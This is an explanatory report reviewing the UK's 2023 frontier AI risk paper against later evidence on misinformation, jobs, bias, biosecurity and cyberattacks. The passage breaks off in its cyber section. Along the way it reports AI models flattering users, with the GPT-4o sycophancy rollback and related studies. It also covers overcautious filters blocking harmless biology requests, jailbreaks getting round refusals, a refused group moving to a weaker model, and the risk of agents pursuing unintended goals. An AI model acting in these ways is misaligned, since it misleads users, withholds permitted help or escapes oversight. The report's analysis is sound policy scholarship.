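# The UK's 2023 frontier AI discussion paper on societal harms, misuse and loss of control

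## What was the paper, and how was its chapter on risk put together?

*Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* is a UK government discussion paper on what the most advanced AI systems of 2023 could do and what harm they might cause. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it on 25 October 2023 to inform discussions at the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The summit brought together governments, AI companies, academics and a few civil society groups, and one of its aims was a shared understanding of the risks.

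The government says on the paper's web page that the text does not represent government policy. Eight outside experts reviewed it: Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University; John McDermid of the University of York; Paul Christiano, who later joined the US AI Safety Institute; and Sara Hooker, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman and Alexander Babuta. According to the acknowledgements, the paper does not represent the reviewers' views either, since they "only provided comments for consideration".

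In the paper, frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that met this definition in October 2023 therefore stops meeting it once better ones arrive. The definition excludes powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In late 2023, frontier AI was mainly the large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. They wrote fluent prose and working code and scored well in school exams, but also stated falsehoods with confidence. AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, often got stuck in loops.

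Two companion reports came out with the paper. Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI*, by the Government Office for Science, covers the main uncertainties, the risks future systems might pose and scenarios for 2030. Annex B, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, covers systems that create text, images and other content, but only up to 2025 and excluding military uses. In its press release for the launch, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the government described the whole publication as drawing on intelligence assessments, but in the list of its parts it described only Annex B that way. In February 2024 the government promised a full report on the 2030 scenarios "shortly". It added Annex C, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, to the web page on 28 April 2025.

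### Cross-cutting risk factors and the three headings

The chapter on risk opens with "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that can make many different dangers worse. Individual risks follow under three headings. Societal harms are unintended results of the ordinary use and spread of AI. Misuse is the use of AI by someone who wants to cause harm. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct or correct AI systems that shape important outcomes. The paper presents these risks as salient examples and does not try to cover every important one.

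The paper describes seven main factors, some technical and some economic:

- Safeguards are fragile. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users get round the refusals with "jailbreaks", and telling the model to answer with a yes is often enough. Thousands of published papers on the problem had not solved it.
- Goals are hard to specify. Nobody can write a complex goal out fully in code, so developers train models to score well on measures derived from people's preferences, and the models learn an approximation. People's values also differ, so a perfect technical method would leave open whose goals to specify.
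- Evaluation is immature. Developers design a learning process and then have to find out what it produced, because the hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model do not map onto concepts a person can read. Tests of its behaviour cannot try every input.
- Use is hard to track. Once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it, strip out its safety features at low cost and run it in private. A developer who keeps the model and sells access can monitor use and withdraw it, but others may still extract some of its abilities. The makers of the open model Alpaca, for instance, trained it on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and it lacked GPT-3.5's safety features.
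- Standards are missing. Bodies such as ISO and IEEE were still writing them, and governments had little capacity to check models themselves.
- Incentives are weak. As with carbon emissions, much of the harm from an unsafe product falls on people other than its maker, and a company that adopts strict safety rules alone may lose ground to rivals.
- The market may concentrate. High training costs keep smaller firms out, and leaders can widen their lead with data from their users. Customers then have less choice and less say over their personal data.

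Immature evaluation methods can contribute to societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Suppose a developer tests a model on a sample of tasks and releases it. The tests may miss a bias against job applicants with certain names, which then affects hiring wherever employers use the model. They may miss a skill in planning laboratory work, which a would-be poisoner discovers. They may also miss that an agent built on the model pursues a goal its developers never intended, and people may hand it important decisions before anyone notices. Milder versions of the second case had already occurred, as *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* reports that users often found abilities that testing before release had not revealed.

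The chapter groups risks by how the harm comes about, which puts closely related risks under different headings. False information is treated as a societal harm when a chatbot invents it and as misuse when a propagandist requests it. Maliciously giving an AI system the goal of preserving itself appears under loss of control, although it is plainly misuse. The paper also describes discrimination by a biased model as "a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in a way its developers did not intend, and much of the discussion of loss of control is about the same mismatch. These overlaps strengthen the case for starting with the causes that the risks share. Better evaluation would help with the risks under every heading, whichever a reader finds most credible, and the paper's main conclusion is that more research is needed.

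### Trust as the "overarching risk"

The drafters wrote in the introduction that the "overarching risk" is "a loss of trust in and trustworthiness of this ...", because it would permanently deny present and future generations the benefits of AI. The chapter does little to support this claim. The drafters presented the other risks as problems to address so that those benefits could follow.

The drafters gave no argument for ranking lost benefits above a biological attack, or above the permanent and catastrophic loss of control that many experts feared. People can also trust AI too much, and the drafters cited surveys in which many users overestimated the reliability of generative AI. This ranking does fit the government's wider policy. In Annex B, officials warned that "disproportionate public anxiety" could keep people from adopting the technology. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*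 (2024), the UK government's response to a consultation on AI rules, ministers presented safety as a means to public adoption.

### The probability yardstick

Annex B states its forecasts in the terms of the probability yardstick, a UK government scale that ties everyday words to ranges of probability. The annex prints seven bands:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
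| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Some of these terms are stronger or weaker than they sound. If the forecasts are sound, about three in ten events that officials call "unlikely" should happen. A "realistic possibility" is at best an even chance. The bands also leave gaps, so no term covers a probability of 22%.

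The paper itself uses the same vocabulary. Its chapter on misuse repeats, nearly word for word, the statement in Annex B that AI will "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers, which means a probability of 95% or more on the yardstick. The paper uses no such term for the chance of losing control of AI, and instead reports that experts disagree.

### The summit's narrower scope

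The paper covers societal harms first, but the summit's organisers focused on the other two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, as they explained in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction*. They thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were better left to work already under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and to each country's own policy.

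More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners criticised the AI summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 30 October 2023. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data; the Trades Union Congress; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, coordinated the letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quoted it at length. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and said it was too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks from systems whose makers were helping to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm were algorithms firing workers, lenders profiling loan applicants by postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They also complained that the people most exposed to such harms were not properly represented at the summit.

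In the summit introduction, last updated the day after the letter, officials answered this kind of criticism by writing that they did not mean to minimise the wider risks and that the summit should complement existing efforts without duplicating them. Sunak had given another reason for the summit's focus in his speech of 26 October, as Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported. He said that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet, but that the consequences would be very serious if it came about. Neither reason answers the complaint about who took part. The subjects discussed were closer to the critics' concerns than the letter suggests. Michael Frank, in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, listed four categories of risk that delegates discussed, one of which included bias, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth. Even so, most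 of the civil society organisations in town met at a separate venue, the British Library.

The letter was aimed at the summit and is poor evidence of how people received the paper, which does discuss bias in hiring and lending. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* is better evidence. The centre, a British press office for science, gathered these comments on the day of Sunak's speech, so they are quick, and many concern the speech more than the paper. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved to find more attention to known, near-term harms than he had expected, but called the neglect of AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight". Kerry McInerney, who studies AI ethics at Cambridge, did not want bias and misinformation pushed aside as "mere 'social harms'". Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds objected to the focus on frontier AI, since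 most of its risks apply equally to the narrower systems that organisations already buy and use.

Two researchers whose work the paper cited disagreed about the risks. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, who had co-written a report on AI and biological attacks, judged them "not over-hyped" and argued that governments could not wait for evidence of harm. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath argued that language models have no emergent reasoning abilities, and so no hidden dangerous abilities, and that talk of existential threat draws attention away from real problems. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, credited the paper with a "bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. This overstates the paper's position, since it described the scenario as one that some experts feared and others disputed.

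### What became of the three headings

The UK government kept the paper's three risk headings after the summit but added to them. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), which set out plans for a state body to test advanced models, cites the paper, summarises its three kinds of risk and names four areas for early evaluations: capabilities useful for misuse, societal impacts, loss of control, and the safety and security of the systems themselves. The fourth area includes tests of whether safeguards hold, so weak safeguards, which the paper treats as a background factor, became a separate subject of testing.

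In its February 2024 consultation response, the government kept the categories of societal harms and misuse but renamed loss of control "autonomy risks". A footnote records the change without giving a reason. The new label is milder because it names a property of the machines and doesn't mention people losing control. The government also expanded the societal harms category to include copyright, data protection and competition between AI firms.

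The international scientific report that countries at the summit had agreed to support rearranged the risks more extensively. The UK asked Bengio to chair it, and Narayanan and McDermid, who had also reviewed the discussion paper, became senior advisers. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition of May 2024, kept a section on cross-cutting risk factors but grouped the risks as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse became malicious use with almost no change. The report split societal harms, putting bias under malfunctions and jobs under systemic risks, and made loss of control one of several malfunctions. It also added a section on the environment, whose absence from the discussion paper had troubled Mittelstadt. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, the first full edition, kept the three groups but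 dropped the section on cross-cutting factors and covered technical and societal challenges in a chapter on managing risk.

| Subject | The paper, October 2023 | Interim report, May 2024 | Second full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Societal harms | Malfunctions | Outside the scope |
| Jobs | Societal harms | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
| Cyber and biological attacks | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
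| Loss of control | A heading of its own | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
| Market concentration | Cross-cutting factor | Systemic risks | No section of its own |

In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used the same three groups but listed fewer risks in them. Only two systemic risks remain, those to jobs and to "human autonomy", which here means people's ability to make informed choices and is unrelated to the "autonomy risks" of 2024. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement bodies with a broader remit, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. The government had defended the summit's agenda in much the same way in 2023.

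## What did it say about information, jobs and bias, and how has that held up?

The discussion paper's section on societal harms covers the information environment, the labour market and bias. Almost all the detail is in the main paper. Annex A lists misinformation and biased decisions among present risks but leaves the detail to other publications.

The paper's account of bias was more specific than its accounts of information and jobs. A researcher can test much of it by changing the name on a CV and checking whether a model's answer changes. On information, the paper mostly listed possible effects, although one of them, a loss of readers for news sites, is easy to measure. It made such limited predictions about jobs that almost any outcome would fit them.

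### Information

The drafters' main worry was that people and institutions would act on false information and come to distrust true information. Nobody has to intend this, and the paper treats deliberate disinformation separately, as misuse. The damage could come about in several ways:

- Realistic fakes become cheap. Content that falsely portrays people or events can mislead those who come across it, whatever its maker had in mind.
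- Chatbots state falsehoods. A user who doesn't notice passes the false answer on.
- Models flatter. They tend to repeat a user's own opinions back, a habit that researchers call sycophancy, and this could harden skewed or radical views.
- True material loses credit. Once anyone can fake a video, people can dismiss a real one. The drafters cited a 2023 court case in which Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be fakes.
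- Search engines answer questions themselves. Readers then have less reason to visit news sites, which lose income that helps to pay for debunking false stories.

The discussion paper gave little evidence linking AI to harm from misinformation. It cited a 2022 finding by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that 30% of British adults who go online are unsure whether information is true or don't consider the question. That finding shows how vulnerable people were before chatbots came into wide use, so it can't show that AI made them more so. The paper also listed incitement to violence and worse public health crises among the possible harms, but its sources were a report on Facebook before the attack on the US Capitol and an article on COVID-19 misinformation, neither of which concerns generative AI.

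But "Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI" said that many of these harms were not new, and that AI might only speed up existing trends. It said AI could also help, as in an experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023), where a chat assistant improved conversations between people arguing about gun control by suggesting more considerate wording.

The discussion paper was rightly cautious about watermarking, another possible remedy. To watermark text, a developer makes the model slightly favour certain words, chosen with a secret key. Anyone with the key can count those words and work out whether the model probably wrote the text. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a user can weaken it by rewriting the text or asking another model to paraphrase it. The discussion paper warned that users might escape detection in ways like this, and that new bodies set up to verify content could concentrate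 power in the big companies. Google has since shown that watermarking can work at scale. Dathathri and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested it on nearly 20 million answers from the chatbot Gemini and found no loss of quality. They acknowledged that paraphrasing remains a weakness, and that nobody can make every user of an openly released model apply a watermark.

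#### Flattery, search and voting

Evidence on flattery is now much stronger. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too eager to please. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training that had limited flattery. None of OpenAI's checks before release measured flattery, an example of the immature evaluation that the discussion paper lists as a cross-cutting risk factor.

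In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when a user described deceiving someone. In two experiments with about 1,600 people, flattering answers about a personal conflict left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. Participants also rated the flattering answers higher, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery. Because the experiments dealt with personal conflicts, the study does not show that flattery draws people towards political extremes, a concern raised in the UK discussion paper.

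The prediction about search looks right in direction. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because the study was not an experiment and Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer may settle anyway. The figures cover websites of every kind, so they don't show how much traffic news sites have lost.

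Voting advice is a clear case of false information without ill intent. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Nobody knows how many people missed a vote because of a wrong answer.

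### Jobs

The UK government paper does not forecast job losses. The drafters called the effects on work "uncertain and shapeable" and wrote that new technology often causes temporary disruption while some workers move within or between jobs. They added that technology had reduced the need for dangerous labour and that AI was already reducing administrative work in some roles. They also thought the economy might return to its pattern before 1980, when new roles roughly made up for those lost to automation.

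The paper's most specific claim, taken from a 2023 study by the bank Goldman Sachs, is that IT, finance and law were the sectors most exposed to disruption, and education, manufacturing, agriculture and mining the least. In studies like this, exposure is an estimate of how much of the work AI could do. It doesn't predict whether employers will replace workers or get more out of them, so a highly exposed sector could still grow. The list of sectors leaves out office administration, although the paper's description of the Goldman Sachs chart identifies administrative jobs as likely to see a lot of automation.

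#### A garbled statistic

The discussion paper illustrates how work changes with the claim that "in 1940, 60% of job categories today didn't exist". Its source was the MIT economist David Autor, whose finding is about workers, not job categories. According to SciTechDaily, he estimates that roughly 60% of US workers now have jobs of a kind that didn't exist in 1940. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) reached this result in *New Frontiers* by linking eight decades of new job titles to US census records.

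The share of workers in new kinds of work can differ greatly from the share of job categories that are new. For example, if an economy has 100 workers in ten job categories, and four of those categories are new and employ 60 people, then 60% of workers are in new kinds of work but only 40% of categories are new.

The drafters also used the figure as an example of temporary disruption, but it is evidence that new work appears over a long period. It is little help in judging how quickly that happens or who gets the jobs. In later research, summarised in the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work*, the same team found that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. New work also pays more because it requires scarce expertise, so a person whose old job disappears may not be qualified for it.

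#### What the data show so far

The most detailed evidence comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of its client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

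They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment across the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

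This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps workers with their tasks. Young workers may be more affected because models are good at knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

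Whether AI caused the gap is much less clear. When the first version of the study came out in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new version, adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis. The researchers present their results as descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

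French data point the same way. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are also ending, which helps explain how hiring can fall without visibly reducing employment. Total employment at firms that report using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

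Firms may still be adjusting. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and that firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, considers it too early to determine the total effect on employment.

Canadian evidence gives more reason for doubt. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. In November 2026, MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*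 reported that a later Statistics Canada study had found little evidence that AI caused the decline. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to the news site Head Topics, which covered the same study. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people were having more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, but workers lost or left jobs at about the same rate in more and less exposed ones.

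So far the discussion paper's caution about total employment looks justified. Its list of sectors also has some support, since France's DG Trésor places the first redundancies attributable to AI mainly in finance and IT. But the paper overlooked age, because it considered workers who lose one job and move to another, while the people most affected in the American and French data are those trying to get a first job. Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

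### Bias

Models learn from books and web pages that contain stereotypes and reflect past discrimination. The drafters wrote that models can reproduce and magnify these patterns, and that the data also favour the cultures that produce most online text. They were most concerned about recruitment, lending and health care, where a biased decision can do serious damage. A person turned down for a loan may never find out whether race or gender played a part, because even the developer can't trace how the model reached its answer.

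*Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* said that deleting race and gender from the data had generally failed to prevent bias, because models can infer them from names, locations and other details. Suppose a bank used to approve 80% of applicants from group A and 50% of equally creditworthy applicants from group B. It trains a model on those decisions after deleting each person's group but keeping their postcode. There are two postcodes of equal size, and 90% of applicants in the northern one belong to group A, while 90% in the southern one belong to group B. The model can therefore use postcode to infer an applicant's likely group and reproduce much of the gap in approvals.

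| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants in group A | 90% | 10% |
| Share of applicants in group B | 10% | 90% |
| Past approval rate, which the model learns | 77% | 53% |

The model's data has no group column, but the model has learned that southern applicants are worse prospects. If it approves people at these rates, about 75% of group A and 55% of group B will get loans. Deleting the column narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to about 19. If the bank also gives the model names, schools and shopping habits, the model can predict each person's group more accurately and the gap will widen again.

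The discussion paper also warned that bias could feed on itself. A biased model writes text, people post it online, developers train the next model on it, and that model learns the bias in a stronger form. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that something like this can happen. When the researchers trained each model in a series on the output of the one before, the rarer patterns in the original data disappeared first, which is a bad sign for minority languages and views. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models did not collapse when developers kept the original human data and added the AI text to it, which is closer to what happens in practice. Developers can therefore do a good deal to prevent the loop.

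The discussion paper adds two qualifications about bias. Developers can reduce it when they choose the training data, during training, or afterwards. Some differences in treatment are also legitimate, such as a dose of medicine that depends on age, so an auditor can't count every difference as discrimination.

#### What audits have found

Audits of language models confirm that bias persists, but it doesn't always run in the direction one would expect from the training data. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that match CVs to job descriptions and found that they favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested leading chatbot models. When the tests included realistic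 details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

One plausible explanation is that developers had trained the newer models against the older prejudice and overcorrected. If so, the discussion paper's account of models absorbing society's biases and passing them on is incomplete, because attempts to correct one bias can introduce another. Karvonen and Marks did confirm the discussion paper's point about indirect clues. The models inferred race from details such as an applicant's college, and their written reasoning gave no hint of it.

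*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the description of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBT patients six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as rich.

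#### Bias as an alignment problem

"Capabilities and risks from frontier AI" called bias "a kind of alignment problem" to argue for more research on both alignment and ethics. The comparison works when a developer wants fair decisions and gets unfair ones. It works less well for the bank in the example, whose model was trained to copy past decisions and does so. The people who chose that training target are at fault, and better methods for making models follow their developers' intentions would not fix the problem.

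The research methods do overlap. Karvonen and Marks used techniques from interpretability, the study of how models work internally, to find and neutralise the patterns inside the models that tracked race and gender. This brought the differences in interview rates below 2.5% with little effect on the models' other abilities, whereas telling the models not to discriminate had not worked reliably.

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Officials did not argue that developers had solved the problem of bias. British employers and lenders must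 still obey the Equality Act 2010 when they use AI, but an applicant who suspects discrimination must first show some evidence of it, which is hard for the reasons given in the 2023 paper.

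## What did it say about weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and was it right?

The paper's section on misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. For weapons and cyberattacks, it separates what models could already do, what they might do later and what harm could follow. This is useful because a model can explain laboratory methods well without making anyone more able to build a weapon. The part on disinformation doesn't make these distinctions, so it is harder to tell which claims describe 2023 and which are predictions.

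Much of the paper's section on these threats comes from Annex B, the UK government's assessment of risks up to 2025. The paper repeats the annex's forecast about less sophisticated attackers but changes "generative AI" to "frontier AI" and drops the 2025 horizon. Both changes make the claim worse, because nobody can show that an undated forecast was wrong, and attackers don't need a frontier model if an older or openly released one is good enough. The paper also leaves out the annex's most testable forecast, that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025, and says only that future systems might carry out attacks on their own.

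### Biological and chemical weapons

The discussion paper said AI's effect on biological and chemical risks was still limited. Models could tailor scientific explanations to the user and had some ability to plan and troubleshoot experiments, but significant barriers to laboratory work remained. The paper predicted that models would improve and make specialised biological design tools easier to use. That has begun to happen. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly run some design work by themselves.

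The paper also acknowledged that no study had yet compared AI with existing tools such as web search. That comparison is the right test of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from AI, because a would-be attacker already has the web. Suppose 30 out of 100 novices complete a task with a chatbot. If 28 out of 100 can do it with a search engine, the chatbot has helped about two people, and withdrawing it would hardly reduce the danger. If only five can do it with a search engine, the chatbot has helped about 25. Researchers can't distinguish these cases without testing a search-engine group.

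#### What controlled studies have found

The first controlled studies tested planning on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, describes two of them. OpenAI gave 100 biologists and students a written exercise and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy at most slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

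By early 2025 models were much better at answering biology questions. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But nobody knew how far such scores carried over to laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. It had only ten participants, too few to settle the question.

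*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. In summer 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to work out how to do five tasks without a teacher or written instructions. Together, the tasks model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models with their safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

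Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but can't distinguish a modest one from none. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

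*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that wrong advice from the models was one cause of this result. Some readers had taken the result as proof that tacit knowledge, the skill people gain only through practice, protects against biological attacks. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work, and the models often advised them badly. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, only 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The paper also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find that AI helps novices more.

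*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, even the modest gains in the trial could matter. AI already makes a large difference to work done entirely on a computer. In one study of eight sets of such tasks, described in the 2026 review, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

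Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 exercise that compared the company's new model, Beam, with the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an aid to novices planning a biological attack. Such a comparison can show whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from models people already have, but not how much more AI helps novices than web search alone. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result.

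Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.2 model with experts. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the company's Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These time savings are people's estimates, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group working without AI.

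The paper's caution about biology was right for the models of 2023. Laboratory work was also still a barrier in the one large trial, but that trial is already out of date. None of the controlled studies tests the paper's parallel claim about chemical weapons.

#### Safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic judged, without waiting for a trial to show large uplift, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company added in its *System Card* (2026) that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

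Anthropic therefore sells the same underlying model in two versions. When it launched Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, it sent questions on some risky topics to a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August for that reason, but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos, the less restricted version, under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

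One company's filters can't stop a user from switching to another company's model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. When Claude refused to help one group, which had ties to a military research institute, the group turned to another model with weaker safeguards. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, cautioned that the cases don't show any of the research was part of a weapons programme. The same work can contribute to vaccines and medicine. Gounder also noted that no US law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught the requests or to publish the cases.

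### Cyberattacks

*Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* said that AI gave unskilled hackers only limited help in 2023, because models often invented facts or gave useless answers. AI already saved skilled hackers time, for example by helping them rewrite malicious software in other programming languages. It also made scams more convincing by imitating trusted voices and writing messages for particular victims. The paper predicted that attacks would become faster and more numerous, and eventually autonomous.

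Help for unskilled attackers has since grown greatly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A political activist with stolen access keys and criminals without state backing each ran campaigns against many victims that, according to Anthropic, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal group collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they show what attackers can do, not how often they do it. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos. This supports the annex's choice of the broader word "generative".

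Annex B was less successful on malware. It said criminals would be less likely to succeed in using AI to create new kinds of malware by 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 had used AI to write malware. This doesn't refute the forecast, since much of that malware may have been of familiar kinds, but it shows that writing malware was a common use of AI among the attackers Anthropic caught.

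#### The forecast about automated hacking

Annex B called it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, which means a probability of 25–35% on the yardstick. It did not define full automation, and its deadline was unclear. Elsewhere it referred to "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025.

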